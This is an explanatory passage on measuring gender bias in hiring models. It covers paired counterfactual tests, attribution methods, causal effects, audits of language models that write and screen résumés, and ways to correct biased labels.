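If 10% of the people in each guessed group are misclassified, the 12-point gap would appear as 9.6 points. Vargas and Delgadillo saw a similar slight decline in most of their datasets when they flipped the recorded attribute at random. An assessor who knows the error rates can divide by the factor in brackets, here 0.8, to recover the true gap. The correction fails if the mistakes are related to selection. For example, recruiters who infer gender from names may treat a woman with a male-sounding name as a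 man, and the guessing tool would do the same. The measured gap would then be the gap between apparent genders, and scaling it up would exaggerate the recruiters' bias.

Kenfack and colleagues warn that wrong guesses about people's sensitive attributes can cause further harm. They also describe methods that don't use these attributes and try to improve a model's results for the group it performs worst on, without identifying that group. Such methods may help some people, but an employer can't use them to find out whether its model disadvantages women. The employer can get better data for that by asking applicants their gender in a voluntary question and hiding the answers from recruiters.

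## Measuring how much gender changes an individual output

An employer can use a paired test to check whether gender changes its model's outputs, even if it never recorded its applicants' gender. The test runs the model on a female and a male version of each application and compares the results. Because both versions describe the same qualifications, differences in ability between women and men cannot affect the comparison.

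### Running a paired test

With n applications, the estimate is

> effect of the gender signals = (1 / n) × Σ (output for male version − output for female version)

The output can be a score or a decision, with 1 for "selected" and 0 for "rejected". Suppose the employer in the running example tests 200 of its applications and gets these decisions:

| | Female version selected | Female version rejected |
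|---|---|---|
| Male version selected | 50 | 19 |
| Male version rejected | 7 | 124 |

The model selects 69 male versions and 57 female ones, a difference of 6 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 26 discordant pairs, in which the model selects only the male version (19 pairs) or only the female version (7 pairs). If the model favored neither gender, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 2.9% of the time (exact McNemar test). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is 6 ± 5 points. Comparing 200 women with 200 different men at the same selection rates would give a wider interval, 6 ± 9 points, because the people would also differ in other ways.

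The number of pairs an assessor needs depends on how many are discordant. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a paper on testing video models, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting:

> smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of discordant pairs / n)

With 13% of pairs discordant, as in the example, 200 pairs are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7 points. Detecting 2 points would take about 2,550 pairs. Researchers who generate their own applications can produce that many, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 48,048 gender pairs. An employer with fewer applications can write several versions of each with different names, but those versions are not independent, so the employer has to treat all versions of one application as a cluster when calculating the confidence interval.

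### Choosing which signals to change

A first name is the easiest signal of gender to change, but it can also suggest social background and nationality, so Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided names in *JobFair*. They took 300 résumés without names or other signs of gender and added the line "Gender: Male", "Gender: Female" or nothing. If the scores for the two genders differ, the version with no line shows whether the model raised one or lowered the other.

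However, a model might ignore an explicit gender label and still react to names, so a test should use the signals that real applications contain. To keep names comparable, Isley and colleagues replaced each applicant's name with that of a past applicant from the same country. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, measured the effect of names separately. In one run, the researchers changed the gender words but kept the name, so a patient named Keisha was described as a 59-year-old man. In another, they kept the gender but changed the name from Keisha to Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. If outputs change as much in the second run as in the main test, the model may be reacting to particular names rather than to gender.

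When a test changes an applicant's gender, the rest of the application must fit the new gender. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, made eight versions of each of 801 applications for teaching jobs, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and removed mentions of a husband or wife. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, since a women's college would contradict a male name. Memberships such as "women's chess club" should be changed to "men's chess club" rather than deleted, because deleting the line would also remove an achievement.

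Some cases have no believable second version. *EQUITRIAGE* left out 22 patients with conditions such as pregnancy for this reason.

To check that their changes worked, Gaebler and colleagues also asked the language models to state each applicant's gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended gender. Without this check, an assessor could mistake a model that didn't detect the gender signals for one that detected them and treated women and men equally.

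### When the same input produces different outputs

Language models' outputs are often partly random, so two runs on the same application can give different decisions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a model ten times on each of 16 invented patients without changing anything. The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The 13% of discordant pairs in the hiring example could therefore come entirely from random variation.

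Many audits report the share of pairs that are discordant, often called the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why it is a poor measure of bias. For a yes-or-no decision with one run per version,

> expected flip rate = average disagreement of each version with itself + (difference in selection probability)²

Suppose a model selects the male version of an application 60% of the time and the female version 50% of the time. Two runs of the male version disagree 48% of the time and two runs of the female version disagree 50% of the time, for an average of 49%. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 50%, only one point higher than that average, although the male version has a 10-point advantage. The average difference between the versions would show the full 10 points.

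The researchers recommend running each version several times, reporting each type of decision separately, and testing whether the differences favor one group. One run per version is enough to test for an average effect over many applications, but finding the effect on a single application takes repeated runs. The assessor should also use the same settings as the employer, including temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. If the employer uses a higher temperature, a test at zero examines a different decision process. At zero, three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer no longer gave contradictory outputs, but a fifth model, run on a company's servers, still did in 2.3% of comparisons.

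As with selection rates, opposite effects in different jobs can cancel out in the average, so the assessor should also calculate the difference for each job.

### What a paired test misses

A paired test measures only the effect of what the assessor changes. Suppose a model takes 10 points off for a career break, and 30% of women but 5% of men have had one. Women lose 3 points on average and men lose 0.5. A paired test that changes only gender shows no effect, because the male and female versions of an application both contain the break or both lack it.

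The assessor can measure this penalty with a second test that removes the break and leaves the gender signals unchanged. Multiplying the 10-point penalty by the 25-percentage-point difference in how common breaks are gives the 2.5-point gap. Whether the penalty is fair depends on whether career breaks affect how well people do the job.

Gaebler and colleagues describe a model that deletes names and pronouns before it scores applications. It would pass any test that changes only names and pronouns, but could still penalize women based on the remaining text. In their data, a classifier could predict gender quite accurately from the redacted applications.

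Sonna and Grastien identify a more basic problem, using the credit records in which all the single people borrowing to buy a car were men. One model could approve all single people who want a car loan, and another could approve only the single men among them. Both would make the same decision about everyone in the records. But changing the recorded gender would affect only the second model's decisions, because the test creates single women who want car loans, and the records contain none. An assessor should therefore check whether the altered applications resemble real ones, and not treat a passed test as proof that gender plays no part.

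### Attributing an output to its inputs

Another group of methods divides the credit for an output among a model's inputs. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure an input's influence by replacing its values at random:

> influence of an input = quantity of interest − the same quantity after randomizing that input

In one example, a moving company uses a model that receives gender and lifting ability, among other inputs, and approves 20% of the women. Replacing each woman's gender with a randomly drawn one leaves that share unchanged, while doing the same with lifting ability raises it to 40%. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, although gender is correlated with its decisions.

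Randomizing one input at a time can miss the combined influence of several inputs. Suppose a model selects only applicants who have both a degree and a license. For someone with neither, randomizing one of the two never changes the decision. Datta and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income records and found that, for more than half the people, no single input had any influence on the result.

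Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by considering every combination of inputs. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, give the formula:

> Shapley value of input i = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep this person's values and the others take values drawn from other people. The formula averages how much the output changes when i is added to S, over every possible order of adding the inputs.

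Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants who have both a degree and a license, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a degree and, independently, half have a license, so the average output is 0.25. For an applicant with both, fixing the degree first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and fixing it after the license raises it from 0.5 to 1. The degree's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.375. The license has the same value, and the two add up to 0.75, the difference between this applicant's output and the average.

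#### Why a deleted attribute gets no credit

Deleting gender from the inputs reduces its influence to zero by definition, even if gender can be inferred from the remaining inputs. Datta and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset with and without gender. Removing gender reduced its influence from 0.036 to 0, but its correlation with the model's decisions fell only from 0.218 to 0.215.

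Begley and colleagues found the same effect when they retrained a model on these records to ignore sex without removing the column. The Shapley value of sex fell to zero, and those of marital status and relationship rose. The demographic parity gap shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the model's prediction stayed the same for over 98% of the people in the test data. The retraining would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the Shapley value of sex.

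To fix this, they divide the demographic parity gap itself among the inputs. The inputs' Shapley values then add up to the whole gap, so reducing the credit for one input cannot hide it. An assessor can see which inputs contribute most, though using an input that contributes a lot may still be justified. At the moving company, lifting ability would account for most of the gap.

*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) measures how strongly a part of the model's calculation is associated with the protected attribute and how much that part influences the output. An assessor can use the two measurements together to narrow the search to inputs that both reveal gender and affect the score.

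When inputs are highly correlated, the division of credit between them can be arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an example in which zip code is a model's third most important input, but retraining the model with different random starting values could drop zip code to eighth and raise income to third. The paper recommends training several models and combining their results. To learn what one particular model does, an assessor can also randomize the correlated inputs together.

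### Direct and indirect effects

The causal approach starts with a diagram of what affects what. Gender may affect a score directly, as when a model reacts to a name, or indirectly, through a mediator such as years of experience. Here is a simple linear model, in which "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women:

> experience = 6 + 2 × man + individual variation
>
> score = 40 + 3 × experience + 4 × man

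Men average two more years of experience, perhaps because women have taken more career breaks. The direct effect of gender on the score is 4 points. The indirect effect, through experience, is 2 years × 3 points per year, or 6 points, and the total is 10.

The same calculation works for one person. For example, a woman with seven years of experience has one year more than the average for women. If her gender were different but her individual variation stayed the same, the first equation would give her nine years.

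| What changes | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 years | 61 |
| Gender signals only | 7 years | 65 |
| Experience only | 9 years | 67 |
| Both | 9 years | 71 |

A paired test measures only the 4-point direct effect. In a nonlinear model, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect, for instance if the model rewards each year of experience more for men than for women.

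Suppose the employer removes the direct effect by fitting a new model to the same scores without gender. If half the applicants are men and the individual variation in experience has a standard deviation of two years, the weight on experience rises from 3 to 3.4. The gap between average men and women falls from 10 points to 6.8. A paired test would now show no effect of gender, even though 0.8 points of the remaining gap are left over from the direct effect.

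#### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a strict standard. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's gender been different, along with everything that gender affects:

> P(Ŷ if a woman = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ if a man = y | X = x, A = a), for every output y

X and A are the person's actual inputs and gender. The model in the example fails by 10 points, and removing the direct effect would still leave a gap of 6 points. One score that passes is 40 + 3 × (experience − 2 × man), which gives 61 to both a woman with seven years of experience and a man with nine. But a man with seven years gets 55, so an employer who needs experienced people might object. The formula also uses gender explicitly, which could count as disparate treatment.

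Measuring path-specific effects allows a less strict standard. Someone has to decide which paths are acceptable, since the data can't be used to determine this, and the assessor then measures the effect along the others. If the job requires experience, the employer might accept the 6-point indirect effect and remove only the 4-point direct one. If women have less experience because the same employer refused to promote them, accepting that path would be much harder to justify.

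The direct effect is also much easier to establish. An assessor can change the gender signals and see how the model's output changes, but has to use data about people to infer how gender affects experience. A two-year difference in experience between male and female applicants may partly reflect who chose to apply.

### The objection that gender cannot be changed alone

The causal calculation assumes that it makes sense to change a woman's gender and keep the rest of her the same. Critics point out that gender shapes people's schooling, work and treatment by others from birth, so it may be impossible to describe a man with exactly the same life as a particular woman. If gender partly consists of these experiences, one cannot cleanly separate its effect from the effect of the experiences. Weerts and colleagues likewise regard gender as a social construct with several dimensions.

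This objection has little force against the paired test, which changes a document rather than a person. A hiring model receives only the document, and whether its output depends on the name and pronouns is a factual question. Changing only the document also limits what the test can show. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that swapping a patient's description tests whether the model reacts to those words, which they distinguish from a causal counterfactual about the patient. Assessors who choose different signals of gender are running different tests, so they should report exactly what they changed.

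For indirect effects, an assessor can ask the narrower question of how the score would change if this applicant had two more years of experience, the average difference between men and women in this pool. Answering it requires no claim about the life she would have led as a man. The objection is much stronger against counterfactual fairness, which does depend on such a claim. The nine years of experience in the example come from an equation someone wrote, and nobody can observe whether that number is right for her.

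### Comparing a model's reliance with the evidence

None of these measurements shows how much a model ought to rely on an input that differs between groups. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) addressed this with simulated patients, for whom they knew exactly what each input predicted. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. The hidden group in their simulation was not gender, but the method would work for gender too.

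Each model saw two patients, described by numeric fields, and chose which one to treat first. Two-thirds of the fields always helped predict the patient's risk. The rest were proxies, whose values differed between two groups that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers switched one patient's proxies to the values that patient would have had in the other group and kept everything else fixed. They defined the model's reliance on the proxies as the resulting change in its probability of choosing that patient. Each main condition used 99 pairs of patients, with each pair shown in both orders.

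They compared this reliance with two references. One was the rule that had generated the patients' risk. The other was a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical model, fitted to the same 80 examples with risk scores that the language model had seen in its prompt. The study had four main findings:

1. **The models relied on useless proxies.** With 12 fields and 80 examples, switching proxies that predicted nothing changed the choice probability by 21 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. The regression's average reliance was zero.
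2. **They barely adjusted when the proxies became useful.** As the researchers made the proxies more predictive, the regression's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points. For each point of that increase, the reliance of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by only 0.05 points on average. A repeated measurement of GPT gave 0.28.
3. **The display mattered.** The researchers showed the same useless information either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Ordered levels increased reliance from 10.1 to 26.8 points for Qwen and from −1.5 to 8.6 for Claude. The increases for GPT and DeepSeek were about 5 points, and DeepSeek's could have been due to chance.
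4. **Accuracy did not reveal reliance.** In one comparison, two sets of examples led Claude to rank patients wrongly at similar rates, 27.3% and 25.8%, but its reliance was 10.1 points with one set and −8.1 with the other.

DeepSeek's results show why a reference is useful. Its reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless and 21 points when the regression supported a reliance of 23. A test that measured only the size of the change would have treated these cases as nearly identical.

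The results from real hospital records were more mixed. When Wu and Xiao replaced patients' type of insurance and source of admission with values typical of another racial group, Claude's choices changed by only 0.2 points on average. This small average did not mean that Claude ignored insurance. In a version of the task where Medicaid did predict risk, changing insurance from Blue Cross to Medicaid changed Claude's choices by 40.3 points, compared with 10.4 under the true rule.

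An employer could use this method to check whether its model gives too much weight to job grade or length of service, but it would need trustworthy labels. The researchers had these in the simulation because they knew each patient's true risk. In the running example, a regression fitted to the biased recruiters' labels would score qualified women lower. A hiring model that did the same would then appear to rely on gender exactly as much as the evidence supported.

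## Testing language models that judge people

Suppose the employer in the running example replaces its own model with a large language model that rates each CV from 0 to 100. A paired test still works, but several other checks no longer apply.

The ratings do not use the employer's 340 "suitable" labels, so there is no training label to compare with ability. But if the employer includes past decisions in the prompt as examples, they can reintroduce the recruiters' bias.

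A classical model receives fields that a developer chose, and an assessor can examine them one by one. A language model processes the whole CV, including its tone and choice of words, so the assessor has no list of inputs to check.

The outputs also depend on the prompt. The selection can change with how the employer describes the job, whether it asks the model to rate one applicant or pick between two, and the order in which it lists the applicants. An audit therefore covers one model with one prompt and one set of settings, and an employer that changes any of these needs to repeat the audit.

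### Résumés written and screened by language models

Researchers at Bocconi University tested language models as both writers and judges of résumés in *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Elass (2024) had registered the design two years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The prompt describes the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

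Six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labor market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists them as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both early 2026), DeepSeek 3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 (all late 2025), and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024).

Before anyone screened them, the résumés written for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier that correctly guessed the gender of the person each résumé was for 81% of the time. Leininger and colleagues had found similar traces of gender in German résumés written by smaller, older models.

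Next, the models scored the résumés and recommended salaries. The table combines figures from Antipov and from SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), which collects outside experts' comments on the study.

| Output | Occupations | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Less than 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Score | More than 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
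| Score | All 98 | Almost no difference |
| Chance of passing the first screening (simulated) | Less than 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Recommended pay, gender stated | All 98 | 1.6% lower, or about $79 on $5,000 a month |
| Recommended pay, gender stated | Largest real pay gaps | Up to about $186 a month lower |

The gaps in scores cancel out across occupations, but the gap in recommended pay does not. It is well below the actual pay gap between women and men, but a woman who takes the recommendation as an objective valuation may still ask for less than a man with the same record. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes another study, from Harvard and MIT, in which salary advice for the same candidate differed by gender across 86,000 AI responses.

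#### How a small score gap affects selection

Even a 2.7% difference in average scores can make selection rates differ substantially, depending on the cut-off and on how widely the scores vary. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and men average 80 while women average 2.7% less. With a cut-off of 90, 16% of men and 11% of women pass. The ratio of these rates is 0.71, which is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. With a cut-off of 80, 50% of men and 41% of women pass, and the ratio of 0.83 satisfies the rule. An assessor should therefore apply the employer's actual cut-off to the scores and report the selection rates as well as the average gap.

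#### Separating the wording from the stated gender

A model could give a woman a lower score because of her gender or because her résumé contains less valued wording. To separate these effects, researchers changed the stated gender on the same résumé. This changed some scores, and the wording also had a separate effect.

An assessor can separate the effect of a gender label from the effect of a résumé's wording by scoring four combinations of the two. Suppose a résumé that a language model wrote for a man scores 80 when labeled "man" and 79 when labeled "woman", while one it wrote for a woman with the same career scores 78.5 and 77.5. The label lowers a woman's score by 1 point and the wording lowers it by 1.5, so she loses 2.5 points if she uses a language model to write her résumé and the employer uses one to screen it. A paired test that changes only the label on finished résumés would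 detect only the 1-point difference.

When the researchers gave the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience, the résumés differed less by gender, but the bias in scoring remained. Applicants can therefore reduce the differences in résumés by supplying plenty of facts, but the employer has to address the scoring bias.

These results all come from controlled experiments. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the study was in English, used the US labor market as its reference and did not follow real hiring decisions. It shows how the models can disadvantage women, but not how many women have lost jobs as a result.

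### Telling a model to be neutral

In the PNAS study, adding a sentence to the prompt asking the models to ignore gender changed almost nothing. Telling them to favor women overcorrected, raising women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation. This increase was over seven times the gender gap in male-dominated jobs, and it also applied in jobs where women already scored higher than men.

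Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that this result is important because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias. These employers can easily check whether their instruction works by running the paired test on the same applications with and without it, then comparing the gaps for each job. A reply stating that the model will be fair can't replace this test. If the instruction fails, the employer can try hiding names or editing the model's internals.

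### Audits that seem to disagree

Other audits have reached different conclusions about which gender language models favor. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had models choose between a CV with a man's name and one with a woman's. An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), had models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 real job adverts and asked models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026) compared thirteen models.

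| Audit | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | 22, released by May 2025 | Choose between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| An and colleagues | 5, from 2023 and 2024 | Score one résumé | Women scored higher; Black men scored lower |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Mid-sized open models from 2024 | Choose a man or a woman for an advert | Most models favored men |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | 13, tested by June 2026 | Judge paired applications | From 1.92 points in favor of men to 5.80 in favor of women; two models near zero |

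The percentages and points in the table measure different things, so the sizes of the audits' results aren't comparable. But the results do differ in direction, and there are several possible reasons.

#### The age of the model

Models may have moved from favoring men to favoring women, or towards neutrality, as developers paid more attention to bias. An early abstract from the PNAS project, listed by Elass, reported that the models discriminated against women, whereas the published study found almost no average difference in scores. This is only weak evidence of a shift, because the researchers may have changed other parts of the study as well as the models.

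The other audits don't fit a simple trend. The models that An and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, come from roughly the same period as the open models that mostly favored men. Rozado (2025) found in *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* that larger models and models designed to reason step by step were no less biased than others. The thirteen models in the June 2026 audit differed by up to 7.72 points. An employer therefore cannot assume that a newer or more capable model is neutral.

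#### Scoring one candidate or choosing between two

Rozado provides the best evidence on how the form of the question affects results, because the same models both compared CVs and rated them individually. They favored women when choosing between two CVs but gave women and men almost equal scores when rating CVs one at a time. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes the same contrast.

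Forced choices can magnify a small preference. If a model rates a woman at 80.1 and an equally qualified man at 80.0, the difference in scores is trivial, but a model that always picks the higher score would pick the woman every time. With some random variation in the judgements, the relationship is

> probability of choosing the woman = Φ(d / σ)

Here d is the model's average preference for the woman, σ is the standard deviation of the random variation in the difference between the two candidates, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A probability of 56.9% corresponds to a preference of only 0.17 standard deviations.

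*FAIRE* (2025) shows the contrast between scoring and ranking in a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the model scored résumés directly, male and female names changed the scores by no more than 0.08 points. When it ranked them, the average rank was 1.62 for male résumés and 1.38 for female ones. If it ranked two at a time, these averages mean that one gender came first in 62% of the comparisons.

The form of the question does not determine which gender benefits, though. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also used forced choices, and most of their models favored men. Their task was more artificial than Rozado's, because the models had a job advert but no CVs, so they could only choose by gender or at random. Scoring candidates separately does not guarantee equal treatment either. An and colleagues estimated that the differences in scores they found could change hiring probabilities by about 1 to 3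 percentage points.

#### The order of the candidates

When models compare candidates, they may also favor whoever comes first. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender had. Rozado presented each pair of CVs twice with the names swapped, so the order did not favor either gender overall.

An audit without this precaution could go badly wrong. If the effects of order and gender simply add up, Rozado's averages imply the following:

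| Position of the woman's CV | Chance that the model chooses her |
|---|---|
| First | 50% + 6.9% + 13.5% = 70.4% |
| Second | 50% + 6.9% − 13.5% = 43.4% |

If the woman came second in every pair, an assessor would conclude that the model favored men. If she came second in 70% of pairs, the model would choose women 51.5% of the time and look almost neutral.

Order effects can therefore explain a disagreement only if one of the audits failed to balance the order. They matter more in actual hiring, where an employer may list applicants by the date they applied. If men tend to apply sooner, a preference for the first candidate favors men. Running every comparison in both orders solves this. If the two answers conflict, the employer can treat the candidates as tied and have a person decide.

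Labels can have a similar effect. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", several models tended to choose Candidate A. When each label appeared equally often on the CVs that had carried men's names and those that had carried women's names, the models chose both groups equally often. This supports the conclusion that the names, not differences between the CVs, caused the earlier preference for women.

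#### The mix of occupations

Carrasco Farré thinks the PNAS study explains why earlier audits contradicted each other. In the study, models penalized women in jobs where women are a minority and men in jobs where men are, so an audit's average gap depends on which jobs it includes. If the score gap is 2.7% in each direction, women would score 0.54% lower than men on average in an audit with 60% male-dominated and 40% female-dominated jobs. They would score 1.62% higher if the split were 20% and 80%.

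Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that models recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in female-dominated ones. Other audits show the same pattern. *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) reports that a language model scored women's CVs higher for traditionally masculine roles when they were presented as men's. The test used over 14,000 artificial CVs from six occupational categories in Mexico. When Wang and colleagues tested ten models on résumés without names, seven scored men significantly lower in at least one industry, with the clearest gap in health care.

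But the mix of occupations cannot explain everything. Rozado's models favored women across 70 professions, so men did not have the advantage in any large group of male-dominated jobs. The mix also cannot explain why models differ when they judge the same applications.

A simple formula helps to reconcile these results:

> women's advantage in an occupation = overall shift + slope × (women's share of the occupation − 50%)

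The slope measures how strongly the model follows occupational stereotypes, and the overall shift raises or lowers women's scores equally in every job. With a shift of 0 and a slope of 6 points, women would score 2.7 points lower than men in an occupation that is 5% female and 2.4 points higher in one that is 90% female, much like the PNAS results. With the same slope and a shift of 5 points, women would score higher than men in every occupation, but by less in male-dominated ones. Real models may not follow a straight line, but the formula shows that a correction that brings the average gap to zero would leave the stereotypes in place.

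#### How the model learns the applicant's gender

The audits also signaled gender in different ways. Rozado found that adding an explicit gender field to CVs with names increased the preference for women. The PNAS study repeated its salary test with names instead of a stated gender. In occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women than for men, but GPT-5.4 recommended higher ones. An employer whose applicants give their names but not their gender should therefore not rely on an audit that used a gender field.

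### Where the preferences come from

Developers train a language model in stages, so a preference could come from the initial training text, the example answers used for fine-tuning, or the final training on people's ratings. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines these stages in Olmo 3 (November 2025), an openly documented model. Its fine-tuning data, Dolci-Instruct-SFT, consists of example requests and answers.

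This data contains 2,412,130 female-coded words, such as "she", and 2,239,724 male-coded ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. Even so, most of the 284 occupations in the data are mainly associated with men, including most technical and leadership roles. The exceptions include care-giving and secretarial work. The totals can differ from the pattern in occupations because many female-coded words have nothing to do with a job, for instance in a story about a mother and daughter. A developer who checked only the totals might conclude that men were slightly underrepresented and miss the male skew in occupations.

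Stereotypes in the data do not necessarily lead to a preference for men. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) asked ten models to write stories about people in 106 occupations. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the stories had female characters, while only five occupations were as heavily male. Most lawyers in the stories were female, although people rate the occupation as neutral or slightly male. In the formula above, these results correspond to a large shift towards women and a slope that still follows stereotypes.

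The later stages of training may cause part of that shift. In a comparison of 29 models across 177 occupations, gender had little effect on the hiring decisions of models trained only to predict text. Further training to match people's preferences increased the advantage for women by 396%. This fits Rozado's results but cannot be a general rule, because the open models that mostly favored men had also been through further training. Developers use different examples and ratings, which they rarely publish.

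A stereotyped association does not always affect a model's decisions. *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* found that GPT-4 (2023) strongly associated surgeons with men and nurses with women, but could still evaluate cover letters reasonably. Finding such associations gives a developer a reason to test the model's decisions, but does not show that those decisions are biased.

#### Preferences formed on the job

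Models can also develop preferences that nobody put into their training data. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, July 2026) describes a hiring game that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago adapted from an experiment with people. Language models assigned candidates to jobs and were told after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all had the same chance of success in every job.

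The models nevertheless began to sort the groups into different kinds of work. According to Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026), they did this more than the human participants did. The groups are fictional, so the models could not have learned these preferences from writing about them.

The likely cause is too little exploration. Suppose every candidate has an 80% chance of succeeding as a doctor, but the first Tufa doctor fails and the first Aima doctor succeeds. If the model then hires only Aima doctors, it gets no further evidence about Tufa doctors that could correct its mistake.

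The employer would have trouble noticing, because 80% of its doctors succeed whichever group they come from. Its success rate would be just as high if it had treated the groups equally. It would find the problem only by comparing which groups get which jobs.

This mechanism requires a system that receives the results of its earlier choices. A model that rates each CV in a new conversation, with no record of past hires, cannot develop a preference in this way. But an employer that does feed results back to its screening system cannot rely on a paired test from before the system went into use, and needs to repeat the test as results accumulate. The researchers tried several ways of preventing the sorting, and explicitly rewarding the models for exploration worked most reliably.

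## Correcting labels and reweighting the data

If an assessor finds that the labels are biased, the employer can correct the training data before fitting a new model. The remedies range from the most direct, replacing the labels with better ones, to the least direct, keeping the labels and changing how much each one counts. The less the employer finds out about who was qualified, the more it has to assume about the recruiters' mistakes. In the running example, the recruiters marked 60 of the 200 qualified women "unsuitable" and judged everyone else correctly.

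### Getting better labels

The employer could give future applicants a work test and train on the results instead of the recruiters' decisions, much as the maker of the health-care algorithm replaced its cost label. This assumes that the test doesn't share the recruiters' bias. If the test underrates women, the women the firm hires will tend to do better at the job than men with the same test score.

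Re-labeling past applicants is quicker, but Sengamedu and Pham write in *FAIRLABEL* that it is infeasible for most historical data. Review is expensive, the details behind old decisions may no longer exist, and the new reviewers may be biased too.

Checking a sample is more manageable. Suppose reviewers re-examine a random 100 of the 360 rejected women and judge them correctly. They should find about 17 who were qualified, which implies about 60 among all 360, with a margin of error of about 22. If every woman the recruiters accepted was qualified, the recruiters rejected between 21% and 37% of the qualified women. Reviewers should also check samples of the accepted women and of the men, because the recruiters may have made mistakes there too.

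Correcting those 17 labels would leave about 43 wrong ones in the training data, so a random sample is more useful for estimating error rates and testing models than for repairing the data. Reviewers could correct more labels with the same effort by starting with the rejected applicants whose CVs most resemble those of accepted ones. They would need to apply the same rule to men, since reviewing only rejected women could raise the number of women marked "suitable" but not lower it.

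### Why more data of the same kind can make things worse

Collecting more labels from the same source does not correct label bias. If the same recruiters labeled ten times as many applicants, a model would only learn more precisely that they label 70% of qualified women "suitable".

In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) tested five strategies for choosing which people to label next. One of them, fair active learning, favors people about whom the model is uncertain and whose labels should narrow the gap between groups. The researchers started with ten people from the Adult income records and added others one at a time. They compared the model's predictions with the recorded labels and with a second set, which they made by changing randomly chosen women's labels to positive until women and men had the same positive rate.

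The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the recorded labels, and this gap narrowed as the data grew. Against the second set of labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. A model that predicts a low income for everyone in Adult illustrates how this reversal can happen. By the recorded labels, it is correct for 89% of women and 69% of men. If women should have high-income labels as often as men, it is correct for only 69% of women too.

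The same reversal occurred with 1,471 Twitter posts that annotators had checked for offensive language. For each post, Li and colleagues used the label from whichever annotator was most biased against African American English, and compared the results with more careful labels. These are constructed worst cases, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

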